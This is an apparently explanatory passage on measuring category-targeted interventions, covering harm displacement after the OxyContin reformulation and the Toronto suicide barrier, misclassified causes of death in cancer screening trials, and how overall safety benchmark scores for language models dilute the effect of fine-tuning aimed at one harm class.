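In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used monthly data to estimate that the national trend in heroin deaths most likely changed in September 2010, one month after the old pill was withdrawn from sale. None of the seven other prescription opioids they checked showed a significant downward break in that quarter, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers a less likely cause. They found mixed evidence on another competing explanation, the closure of Florida clinics that had supplied opioids to people from many states. But most of the closures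 came later, and Alpert and colleagues still found a rise in heroin deaths after excluding Florida.

The share of the benefit that was displaced is much harder to calculate. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each point of initial misuse was associated with roughly 0.3 fewer deaths from opioids other than heroin, an estimate not distinguishable from zero. Dividing 2.5 by 0.3 would give a displaced fraction of about 8, but the denominator is too uncertain for that figure to mean much. The category is also too broad because it includes fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, to which some people may have switched, and so combines the target with one of its substitutes. Deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone fell more clearly, though the fall was significant in only some versions of the analysis.

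Counting people instead of deaths gives a different answer. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33% had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those, or about 23% of all the users surveyed, had switched to heroin. Since heroin is more lethal, deaths among the minority who switch could equal or exceed the deaths the reformulation prevented. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the harm removed and the harm added in the same unit, and deaths are a better unit than users if the aim is to save lives.

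Both papers conclude that the reformulation did not reduce total deaths. Evans and colleagues tested for a change in the national trend of deaths involving heroin or other opioids and found none that was statistically significant. They therefore could not reject the hypothesis that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, which is weaker than the claim in their abstract that this happened. Alpert and colleagues likewise found no significant change in total overdose deaths, and acknowledge that there is too much noise to estimate the effect precisely. Neither result rules out a moderate net benefit or harm.

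Evans and colleagues divided states into four groups by how much oxycodone they had received and how common heroin deaths had been. After the reformulation, combined deaths grew more slowly than before in three groups and slightly faster in the fourth, the states with high levels of both drugs. The difference between that group and the states with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin was statistically significant, which suggests that displacement depends on how easily people can find a substitute.

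The displaced fraction could rise or fall in the long run. In a research summary from the American Economic Association, Alpert suggests that the reformulated pill might stop some people from starting to misuse opioids. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulation caused illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. If so, some of the harm fell on people who had never misused OxyContin, and a study that followed only the original users would miss it.

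### The Bloor Street Viaduct

In 2003, Toronto completed a suicide barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct, a bridge where about nine people a year had died by suicide. Sinyor and Levitt (2010) compared the nine years to 2001 with the four years from July 2003. Suicides at the viaduct stopped, but the number of suicides by jumping in the city did not change. *Did the suicide barrier work after all* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with 11 years on each side, 1993–2003 and 2004–2014, and reached a different conclusion. The table gives yearly averages adjusted for population.

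| Place | 2010 study: before | 2010 study: after | 2017 study: before | 2017 study: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloor Street Viaduct | 9.3 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 8.7 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Buildings | 38.5 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| All jumping | 56.4 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 51.3 |

In the first study, the unchanged total could mean that people went elsewhere, or that the data were too sparse to show a benefit. If yearly counts vary only by chance, the difference in all suicides by jumping has a standard error of about 4.5 a year. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9 a year to a rise of about 9, so the total was compatible with anything from almost no displacement to complete displacement. Suicides by all methods combined fell, as HealthDay's *Suicide barriers on bridges may send jumpers elsewhere* noted, but so did suicides by methods other than jumping. With roughly 250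 suicides a year in the city, a four-year follow-up would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a fall of nine a year.

Three features of the data can help distinguish displacement from low power. One is a rise in the categories where people would be expected to go. Low power can hide a real fall in the total, but it does not cause a rise at other bridges, where suicides increased by 5.5 a year, or about 2.6 standard errors.

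Timing also matters, because the barrier could not have caused a rise that began years before it. At the most similar bridge nearby, suicides increased while the barrier was being built and for two years afterwards, then returned to their earlier level.

The last is the size of the rise compared with the fall. The increase at other bridges was 59% of the decrease at the viaduct, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 104%, so displacement could plausibly explain the increase. An increase of 30 a year would have suggested some other cause.

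On these criteria, the first study had reasonable evidence of displacement to other bridges, but the displacement did not last. In the longer follow-up, suicides at other bridges were only 0.4 a year higher than before, or about 4% of the fall at the viaduct. This comparison slightly understates displacement because the "before" period includes the construction years, when suicides at the nearby bridge were already rising. Against the original baseline of 8.7 a year, the increase is 1.3 a year, or about 14% of the fall.

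Sinyor and colleagues attribute the early rise at least partly to press coverage. The newspapers and websites they searched ran 207 articles on suicide and the viaduct from 1998 to 2003, and nearly half mentioned the barrier's cost. Each article about the viaduct was associated with 1.1% more suicides at bridges in the following year, but 0.6% fewer at buildings. Since buildings account for more deaths, the two changes would roughly cancel out. Press coverage may therefore have affected where people died more than how many died.

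The more optimistic conclusion is weakest for buildings, where suicides rose by 3.1 a year. That increase is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2 to a rise of about 9, and a rise of 9 would cancel the entire benefit.

The result also depends on what would have happened without the barrier. Suicides by methods other than jumping fell by 16% between the two periods. If deaths by jumping elsewhere than the viaduct would also have fallen by 16%, there would have been about 40 a year. There were 51, and the difference of 11 is larger than the number prevented at the viaduct. There is no particular reason to expect the trends to match, and Sinyor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for social changes that affect which methods people use. But the Toronto data alone cannot rule out substantial displacement to buildings.

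Studies of other barriers make it less likely that a barrier merely moves suicides to other sites. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pooled earlier research and found 84% fewer suicides at bridges with barriers and almost no change at nearby sites (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.20). An earlier meta-analysis that Sinyor and colleagues cite did find displacement, with a 44% increase at other sites, but suicides by jumping fell by 28% overall in the cities it covered.

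A barrier's benefit is easier to see in the total when its site accounts for more of the deaths. In Victoria, Australia, 41% of suicides by jumping had occurred at a single bridge, compared with 16% at the Toronto viaduct. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* reports that the statewide rate of suicide by jumping fell after a barrier went up at the bridge. Suicides away from bridges became more frequent, so some displacement may have occurred here as well, but it did not cancel the benefit.

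### Nested outcomes

To look for displacement without relying entirely on a noisy total, an evaluator can measure three nested outcomes: the target category, the target plus its likely substitutes, and all categories combined. Each wider outcome includes more of the categories the harm could move to, but also more unrelated events.

In the example at the start of this section, the intervention prevents 100 events in the target category, but 60 of them reappear in one substitute category. The three outcomes are as follows.

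| Outcome | Events without the intervention | Events with it | Fall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Target and substitute | 220 | 180 | 40 | 20 |
| Everything | 1,180 | 1,140 | 40 | 48 |

Counting only the target category gives a precise but misleading estimate, because it leaves out the harm that moved to the substitute. The total and the combined count of target and substitute both measure the true net reduction of 40, but the combined count has a standard error less than half as large. To get the same precision from the total, the evaluator would need almost six times as much data.

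This works only if the middle outcome includes the main substitutes. The evaluator should choose them before seeing the results, as with the target itself, based on what people or organisms could plausibly switch to. When one event can belong to two categories, such as a death involving both heroin and a prescription opioid, adding the separate totals would count it twice, so the combined outcome must count each event only once.

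When there are several plausible layers of substitutes, the evaluator can widen the outcome in stages, as the table does for the longer Toronto study. A ratio below 1 means suicides fell. The third column shows the ratio to expect if the barrier had prevented the deaths at the viaduct and nothing else had changed. If other suicides counted in the outcome had fully replaced those deaths, the expected ratio would be 1.

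| Outcome | Viaduct's share of deaths before | Expected ratio without displacement | Observed ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bridges | 48% | 0.53 | 0.53 (0.40 to 0.71) |
| All jumping | 16% | 0.84 | 0.90 (0.80 to 1.01) |
| All methods | 3.6% | 0.96 | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.93) |

The result for all bridges matches the effect expected if no suicides moved to other bridges, and the interval excludes complete displacement. The interval for all jumping is consistent with either no displacement or complete displacement. The interval for all methods excludes both, because total suicides fell by 36 a year and the barrier could have prevented at most nine of them. Most of the fall must have had other causes, so it is not evidence that people did not turn to other methods.

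## When cases are put in the wrong category

Every category measure depends on someone putting each event in the right category. A laboratory can usually tell one pneumococcal serotype from another, but a doctor who has to decide whether prostate cancer or heart disease killed an 80-year-old man who had both will sometimes get it wrong.

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the fraction of true cases that receive the label, and *specificity* (Sp) is the fraction of non-cases that correctly go without it. If the true rate is p, the rate an evaluator observes is

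q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Here Se·p is the true cases that the label catches, and (1 − Sp)(1 − p) is the false positives. Suppose the true rate is p₀ without the intervention and p₁ with it, and sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

q₀ − q₁ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₀ − p₁)

For any label that does better than chance, the multiplier Se + Sp − 1 is between 0 and 1, so equal errors shrink the absolute effect but cannot reverse it. They can shrink the relative effect much more. In the table, the intervention halves the true rate, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%.

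| True rate | Observed rate | Observed absolute fall | Observed relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 18.8% to 9.9% | 8.9 points | 47% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 1.89% to 1.445% | 0.445 points | 24% |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 1.089% to 1.0445% | 0.0445 points | 4% |

The measured absolute fall is 89% of the true fall in every row. The measured relative fall shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer, because false positives make up a larger share of the count and the intervention does not reduce them.

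Classification errors that differ between arms can create an apparent effect or reverse a real one. If the true rate is 1% in both arms and sensitivity is 90%, but specificity is 99% in the control arm and 99.5% in the intervention arm, the observed rate is 1.89% in the control arm and 1.395% in the intervention arm. An intervention that did nothing would appear to prevent about a quarter of the events. If the intervention halves the true rate, but specificity is 99.5% in the control arm and 99% in the intervention arm, the observed rate is slightly higher in the intervention arm (1.445%) than in the control arm (1.395%).

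### Correcting an observed rate

An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which describes the frequency of positive tests as a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The correction turns an observed rate of 1.89% into 0.0089/0.89, or 1%, the true rate in the table's middle row.

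For a rare outcome, the corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the analyst assumed 98% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be −0.1%. Ausvet, whose online calculator applies the correction, flags results below zero or above one as inconsistent with the assumed accuracy. The calculator also computes confidence limits as if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, which they seldom are. If researchers estimated specificity by testing 1,000 known non-cases and found 10 false positives, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that interval, the corrected rate would range from 0.07% to 1.5%, before allowing for noise in the observed rate.

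The corrected *difference* between two arms varies much less with specificity. If specificity is the same in both arms, the false positives nearly cancel, and over that same range of specificities the corrected fall stays within 0.01 points of 0.5. An analyst with doubtful labels can therefore trust an absolute change more than the rate itself or a relative change, provided the error rates are the same in both arms.

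### Rare categories

Labels can also determine which units are counted as members of the target category. Suppose 0.05% of a million people belong to the category, and a test for membership has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The test flags 450 of the 500 members and about 1,000 of the 999,500 non-members, so only about 31% of the people it flags are members.

If an intervention lowers the failure rate by 10 points among true members and has no effect on anyone else, it lowers the rate by 3.1 points among flagged people. The dilution formula gives this result when the fraction of flagged people who are true members replaces the category share. The table shows how that fraction changes with the rarity of the category for the same test.

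| True category share | Flagged cases that are real | A 10-point effect measured among flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 9.9 points |
| 1% | 90% | 9.0 points |
| 0.1% | 47% | 4.7 points |
| 0.05% | 31% | 3.1 points |
| 0.01% | 8% | 0.8 points |

A stricter test would help. At a share of 0.05%, a test with a sensitivity of only 60% but a specificity of 99.99% would flag 300 true members and 100 others, and the measured effect would be 7.5 points. But the 200 members it missed might, for instance, have milder disease than the ones it found, and the intervention might affect them differently.

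The alternative is to have experts check everyone the original test flagged. If they correctly confirmed 95% of the real members and rejected 99% of the others, about 428 real members and 10 others would remain, so 98% of the group would be real members. This assumes that the experts don't tend to misjudge the same cases as the test. The check also wouldn't find the 50 members the test missed, who make up about one in 20,000 of the almost one million unflagged people.

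### Two ways to mislabel a death

Deaths from any one cancer are a small fraction of all deaths, so small errors in recording the cause of death can seriously distort a screening trial. Black, Haggstrom and Welch named two such errors in a 2002 paper. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Research Examines the Value of Cancer Screening* (2002) explains that *sticky-diagnosis bias* occurs when screening finds a cancer and doctors wrongly blame it for a death that had another cause, which makes screening look worse than it is. *Slippery-linkage bias* has the opposite effect. It occurs when screening or the treatment that follows kills someone, for example through a heart attack during an invasive test, and doctors attribute the death to something else.

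Sticky diagnosis lowers specificity in the screened group. Slippery linkage overlaps with displacement, because a death certificate that lists a heart attack may be accurate even when screening caused the heart attack. Anyone who counts only cancer deaths will miss that death.

Suppose 10,000 people die in the unscreened group, 300 of them from the target cancer, and screening prevents 60 of those 300 deaths. If doctors wrongly attribute 0.6% of the other 9,700 deaths in the screened group to the cancer, they add about 60 deaths to the count, which hides the whole benefit. If screening also kills 60 people and doctors record other causes, the count of cancer deaths still shows a 20% fall, although no fewer people died. Deaths from other causes would be only 0.6% higher than in the unscreened group, which is very hard to notice.

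Black and colleagues compared deaths from the screened cancer with deaths from all causes in 12 randomised trials. According to MDedge's *Do disease-specific mortality effects correlate with all-cause mortality effects in cancer screening*, seven trials tested mammography, three tested stool samples for blood and two used chest X-rays. The two outcomes moved in different directions in five trials. In three of those, deaths from the cancer fell significantly, but total deaths were unchanged or higher. The other two showed no benefit in cancer deaths but a trend in total deaths. Black and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to the two biases and argued that slippery linkage had the larger effect.

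However, chance could produce about as many disagreements. In a trial with 5,000 deaths in the unscreened group, roughly the number in several trials that Lei and colleagues reviewed, a cancer that causes 3% of deaths would account for 150. If screening prevented 30 of them, the difference in total deaths would have a standard error of about 100, so total deaths would be higher in the screened group 38% of the time. In 12 such trials, deaths from the cancer and total deaths would move in opposite directions four or five times on average, even if doctors labelled every death correctly. Five disagreements in 12 trials are therefore weak evidence of mislabelling, although they do not show that the labels were right.

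### Checking the cause of death

In many trials, a panel of experts reviews medical notes instead of relying on death certificates. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death*, which describes the panel for a large British prostate screening trial, accepts that some errors are inevitable when participants are old and have several diseases. It argues that errors unrelated to the trial arm will at worst modestly understate the benefit. A simple calculation supports this. If the cancer causes 3% of deaths and the panel has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, a true 20% fall in cancer deaths appears as a fall of about 15%.

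To prevent unequal errors, trials can hide each person's group from the panel that judges causes of death, but this does not remove every clue. *Verification of the cause of death in the trial of early detection*, from a British breast screening trial, points out that reviewers in earlier Swedish and New York trials considered the cancer's stage at diagnosis when judging whether it had caused a death. Screening finds cancers at an earlier stage, so reviewers may be less likely to attribute deaths to them, even without knowing who was screened. Even a careful autopsy can show only where a cancer that had spread probably began.

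### The case for counting every death

Penston (2011) argues in *Should we use total mortality rather than cancer specific mortality to judge* that the recorded cause of death is often unreliable, whereas the accuracy of all-cause mortality depends only on identifying the deaths.

Prasad (2013), in *Powering cancer screening for overall mortality*, also objects to assuming that screening must save lives if it reduces deaths from one cancer without obviously increasing deaths from other causes. A prostate cancer diagnosis may itself increase deaths from heart disease and suicide, and few trials would link those deaths to screening. Prasad gives the example of a class of drugs that suppress growths in the colon but increase deaths from heart disease.

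Prasad estimates that a trial large enough to detect a change in deaths from all causes might need one to two million people, run for over a decade and cost more than a billion dollars. The same money could pay for about 50 trials of treatments for advanced cancer. But Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, spent nearly $5 billion on cancer screening tests between 2003 and 2008, not counting follow-up tests and treatment. Prasad therefore thinks the trial could be good value for the government as a whole, and suggests that several countries could run matching trials and combine the results.

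### How large the trials would have to be

If a cancer causes 3% of deaths, preventing a fifth of them lowers total deaths by 0.6%. By the 1/e rule, a trial needs about 33 times as many participants to detect the fall in total deaths as to detect the fall in cancer deaths. For 80% power, the cancer comparison requires about 350 cancer deaths in the unscreened group, out of roughly 12,000 deaths from all causes. The all-cause comparison requires about 435,000 deaths in that group.

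*All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* (Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues, 2019) uses a more detailed simulation of 10 million people, in which cancers start, grow and are either cured or not, and about three-quarters of those invited attend screening. The table gives the smallest group sizes at which the expected difference would be statistically significant.

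| Screening | Lifetime deaths from the cancer per 1,000 people: unscreened / screened | People per arm to detect a fall in those deaths | People per arm to detect a fall in all deaths | Follow-up needed for all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung (heavy smokers) | 96 / 76 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 11–13 years |
| Breast | 29 / 22 | 6,000 | Over 300,000 | 16–26 years |
| Bowel | 23 / 18 | 8,000 | 600,000 | 15–20 years |

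The follow-up period for bowel screening comes from the paper's abstract, but its results section gives 12 years. Even these group sizes are too small, because a trial whose expected result only just reaches significance would fail to reach it about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly twice as many people. Breast screening trials had 20,000 to 80,000 participants, and bowel screening trials had 30,000 to 180,000.

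A trial can also follow people for too long to detect a fall in total deaths. Everyone eventually dies, so after enough years the number of deaths is nearly the same in both groups, even if screened people lived longer. The difference in cancer deaths remains, because people who avoided dying of the cancer later died of something else.

### What the trials show about all deaths

*Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* (Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues, 2023) combined 18 randomised trials with a total of 2.1 million participants. It concluded that current evidence does not support the claim that common screening tests save lives by extending them, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel with a flexible tube. The table compares its results with the ratio expected if screening had cut deaths from the target cancer by 20% and changed nothing else.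 The expected ratios use the shares of deaths from Lei and colleagues.

| Test | Ratio of all deaths, screened to unscreened (95% interval) | Expected ratio after a 20% fall in target deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.00) | 0.993 |
| Colonoscopy | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.04) | 0.993 |
| Stool test every two years | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) | 0.993 |
| Mammography | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 0.984 |
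| Prostate blood test | 0.99 (0.98 to 1.01) | 0.992 |
| Lung CT scan | 0.97 (0.88 to 1.08) | 0.949 |

Every interval includes both the expected benefit and no benefit. The trials therefore do not show that screening fails to save lives, and Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, no individual trial was large enough to show an effect on all deaths. But the results limit how large the benefit can be. For example, inviting people to a stool test every two years is unlikely to have reduced total deaths by more than about 1% during the trials.

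The result for sigmoidoscopy is less convincing than it looks. In the four trials that Bretthauer and colleagues used, 408 fewer people died in the screened group than in an unscreened group of almost the same size, but bowel cancer accounted for only 166 of that difference. The other 242 deaths were from causes that sigmoidoscopy has no obvious way to prevent, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Counting all deaths can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a screening test as well as hide it.

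Bretthauer and colleagues also converted the ratios into days of life, which are a worse guide than the ratios. The claim that sigmoidoscopy adds 110 days comes from this conversion. They multiplied the length of follow-up by the relative fall in deaths, so a 2% fall over 15 years became 2% of 15 years, even though most participants were still alive after 15 years. Their death rates imply that sigmoidoscopy prevented about 3 deaths per 1,000 people, so those 3 people would each have to gain about 100 years for the average gain to be 110 days.

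*About cancer screenings and saving lives* adds that many people invited to screening did not attend, and many in the comparison groups were screened anyway. Only about 40% of those invited attended in the colonoscopy trial, and 47% of the comparison group in the American sigmoidoscopy trial had a bowel examination. Both problems make the trials understate the effect of screening on the people who receive it. They affect the results for both cancer deaths and total deaths, so they do not explain why cancer deaths fall and total deaths do not.

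### Counting all the other deaths

Lei and colleagues counted deaths from other causes in response to Bretthauer and colleagues. If screening prevents cancer deaths but does not extend life, deaths from other causes must increase to make up the difference. They would also increase if, as *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* suggests, people at high risk of dying from cancer are also at high risk of dying from other causes, and screening only changes which cause they die from.

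Mislabelling a death moves it between the count of deaths from the screened cancer and the count of other deaths, so an analyst who adds the changes in both still gets the right total. Lei and colleagues could rule out a rise of more than 0.9% in other deaths only by combining trials of different kinds of screening, and about two-thirds of the deaths came from bowel trials. They acknowledge that combining trials this way is a weakness, because a colonoscopy and a course of radiotherapy for breast cancer may cause different harms.

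Recalculating from their data for each cancer separately gives much wider intervals. Other deaths were 1.3% higher with screening in the breast trials (interval from 1.9% lower to 4.6% higher) and 5% higher in the lung trials (from 4% lower to 15% higher). A rise at the top of either interval would more than cancel the expected benefit. The comfortable margin for breast and lung screening therefore depends on assuming that the harm is similar for every type of screening, which is the same problem as borrowing data from other categories to estimate the effect in one. *Is there excess mortality in women screened with mammography* found no change in deaths from causes other than breast cancer after 13 years, but some of the trials it combined had flaws in how they assigned women to groups.

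Lung screening has more direct support. In the US National Lung Cancer Screening Trial, described by Heijnsdijk and colleagues, about 53,000 people at high risk had either CT scans or chest X-rays. After 6.5 years, the CT group had 20% fewer lung cancer deaths and 7% fewer deaths from all causes (95% interval 1% to 14%). In the analysis by Bretthauer and colleagues, the all-cause difference was no longer significant after 12.3 years, perhaps because more participants had died of other causes.

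More recent reviews follow the same pattern. *Effectiveness of sigmoidoscopy or colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (2024) found 26% fewer bowel cancer deaths with screening in five trials (interval 20% to 31%). The ratio for deaths from all causes was 1.03 (0.99 to 1.07) in the three trials it used for that measure, whereas Bretthauer and colleagues found 0.98 for sigmoidoscopy. The expected ratio is about 0.99, so chance probably affected both estimates more than screening did.

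*What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?* (2025) stresses that 11.03% of people invited to colonoscopy died within ten years, compared with 11.04% of those not invited. But bowel cancer killed about 0.28% of the uninvited group, so a 20% reduction in those deaths would have lowered total deaths by about 0.06 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.23 points, so the trial would probably have found a similar difference in total deaths whether or not colonoscopy saved lives.

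For prostate screening, *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* (2026) reports 2.37 more deaths from all causes per 1,000 men invited, with an interval from 4.74 fewer to 11.85 more. In the largest European trial, prostate cancer killed about 6 men per 1,000 in the unscreened group, so preventing a fifth of those deaths would save 1.2 men per 1,000. The interval is far too wide to detect a benefit of that size, or a harm that cancelled it. The review also found 2.1 fewer men per 1,000 with cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, but rated this evidence as very uncertain.

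There is strong evidence that bowel screening prevents bowel cancer deaths. Whether it reduces total deaths depends on whether it also causes a small, unrecorded harm, which no trial so far has been large enough to rule out. Critics are right that this leaves a gap in the evidence, but measuring total deaths, as they prefer, cannot fill it without the enormous trials that Prasad proposes. AuntMinnie's *Study questions evidence that screening reduces mortality* describes a review of 39 screening tests for major diseases, which found that few had reduced even deaths from the disease they were meant to detect.

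### Testing for many cancers at once

A blood test for many cancers targets a larger category, which makes total deaths a more practical outcome. In an American trial that screened for several cancers, those cancers caused 13.7% of deaths. By the 1/e rule, comparing total deaths therefore needs about 7 times as many people as comparing deaths from those cancers, whereas for bowel cancer alone it needs about 30 times as many. The trial showed no significant difference in total deaths after 11 years, but a small one after 17.

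Some developers of these blood tests would rather measure the number of cancers diagnosed at a late stage, because that outcome appears sooner. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* reports on an analysis of 41 trials that compared this outcome with cancer deaths. Screening significantly reduced late-stage cancers in 13 of the trials, but in 62% of those 13, cancer deaths did not fall significantly. Among the trials in which cancer deaths did fall, 44% had no significant fall in late-stage cancers. The two outcomes agreed well for lung cancer but poorly for bowel and prostate cancer, so nobody can assume they will agree for the many cancers that doctors have never screened for. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, as it was with total deaths, because a trial can easily reach significance on one outcome and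 just miss it on the other.

GRAIL, which makes one of the blood tests, objects that a trial lasting 10 to 20 years would evaluate technology that was obsolete by the time the results came out. The US National Cancer Institute still plans to count cancer deaths. It hopes to address the problem by storing the original measurements and blood samples so that researchers can apply newer versions of a test to them later.

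## Safety fine-tuning aimed at one harm class: what an overall score shows

*Safety fine-tuning* is further training of a language model to change how it answers harmful or sensitive requests. It can target a single kind of harm. A company might find that its model answers requests about chemical weapons too readily, train it to stop, and then need to know whether the training worked. In the older, refusal-based form, the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the method introduced with GPT-5, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits. When a user asked for details of a circuit to ignite fireworks, an earlier model with refusal training supplied the calculations. GPT-5 withheld them, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

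A *harm class* is a category of harmful request or response, such as self-harm or chemical weapons. If a developer trains a model only on requests about chemical weapons, that class is the target category and all the others are the remainder. The *unsafe rate* is the fraction of a model's responses labelled as breaking a safety rule. People can't read many thousands of responses, so evaluators usually leave the labelling to a judge model, which can be a general language model or a classifier trained for the task.

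### From prompts to one score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the responses. It usually works as follows:

1. The benchmark's authors draw up a list of harm classes and collect or write prompts for each one.
2. An evaluator sends every prompt to the model, often only once, and records the response.
3. A judge model labels each response.
4. The evaluator averages the labels over all the prompts to get an overall score.

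The category share s in this average is the fraction of prompts that the benchmark's designers assigned to the class. They choose how many prompts concern chemical weapons, for example, whereas the share of deaths due to bowel cancer in a screening trial is a fact about the participants. The chosen share need not match how often users make such requests or how much damage an answer could do.

Safety benchmarks differ widely in how many categories they use and how many prompts they have per category. SORRY-Bench has 44 classes with exactly 10 prompts each in its basic English version (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts and takes its 314 categories from government regulations and company policies (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*). BeaverTails-Eval has 700 prompts in 14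 categories (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). DiagSafe, a newer benchmark from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Labels*, divides 3,489 prompts among 84 labels.

Suppose safety fine-tuning lowers the unsafe rate in one harm class of average size from 50% to 20% and changes nothing else. The table shows how far the overall unsafe rate would fall on each benchmark if every prompt counted equally. The last column gives the standard error of the difference in overall unsafe rate between two models that are each at about 20%.

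| Benchmark | Prompts | Classes | Average prompts per class | Fall in overall rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | 14 | 50 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 10 | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
| DiagSafe | 3,489 | 84 | 42 | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 | 18 | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |

The same training looks 22 times as effective on BeaverTails-Eval as on AIR-Bench 2024, and on a test set made up entirely of the target class, the score would fall by the full 30 points. A bigger benchmark can also be worse at detecting the change. AIR-Bench 2024 has 13 times as many prompts as SORRY-Bench, but it spreads them over so many more categories that the fall in its overall score is smaller relative to the noise.

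The overall score also depends on how harms are divided into classes. If every class gets 10 prompts, splitting "chemical weapons" into "making them" and "using them" doubles the number of prompts about chemical weapons and so gives them more weight in the overall score.

The mix of prompts can also determine which of two models looks safer. About 31% of DiagSafe's prompts are in the DiagAttack subset, where each prompt hides a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking task, such as writing an article. The rest are in DiagBase, which contains direct harmful requests and standard *jailbreaks* (wordings designed to get past a model's safety training).

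| Unsafe rate | DiagBase | DiagAttack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.8% | 47.5% | 18.5% |

GLM-5.3 has the lower overall rate. If DiagAttack had made up less than about 12% of the prompts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have come out ahead with exactly the same responses. (GLM-5.3 reasons before it answers and the other model did not, which may help to explain the rates but doesn't affect this arithmetic.)

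### One class in 44

In SORRY-Bench, a large improvement in one class can have little effect on the overall score. The benchmark has 44 classes of 10 prompts each, so cutting one class from 50% unsafe to 20% means three fewer unsafe responses out of 440, which lowers the overall rate by about 0.7 percentage points. If the other classes have an unsafe rate of 20%, the standard error of the difference between two tests is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/440), or about 2.7 points, which is about four times the size of that drop.

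An evaluator who compared the overall scores would find a significant difference about 6% of the time, barely more often than if the training had done nothing, and the difference would sometimes be in the wrong direction. Even eliminating every unsafe response in the class would lower the overall rate by only 1.1 points. To detect the fall to 20% with 80% power, the benchmark would need about 55,000 prompts with the same mix.

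With only the class's own 10 prompts, an evaluator would detect the 30-point fall about one time in three, but 36 prompts would give 80% power, as calculated in an earlier section. The evaluator can therefore write either 26 more prompts on that one subject or tens of thousands across all subjects.

A buyer who wants to know roughly how often a model fails across many kinds of request may still reasonably prefer a broad average, provided that the mix of requests suits their purpose. Training that changes the score for all 44 classes by 10 points would also show up clearly in that average.

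### Similar totals, different weaknesses

Li and colleagues built DiagSafe partly to show what an overall rate hides. They drew up its 84 labels from public safety guidelines in several countries and grouped them into 34 middle-level and 11 top-level categories. Language models wrote the prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. The researchers then tested 11 models with public weights, without the filters a company might add to a finished product.

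Three of the models had similar overall unsafe rates: 18.6% for Kimi-K2.6, 18.9% for MiniMax-M3 and 20.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their rates for radiological and nuclear requests ranged from 11.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest overall rate of the three, to 26.0% for MiniMax-M3. Li and colleagues conclude that models with nearly identical totals may fail in substantially different categories.

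This gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. The published percentages fit 5 unsafe responses out of 43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13 out of 50 for MiniMax-M3. If the two sets of responses are independent, the difference of 14.4 points has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% interval of −1 to 30. It is also the widest gap among 34 categories, which average about 103 prompts each. If the three models had the same true rate in every category, chance alone would produce at least one gap that wide more than half the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the noise, because all three models answered the same prompts, but it is still a good reason not to treat MiniMax-M3 as a special nuclear risk on these data.

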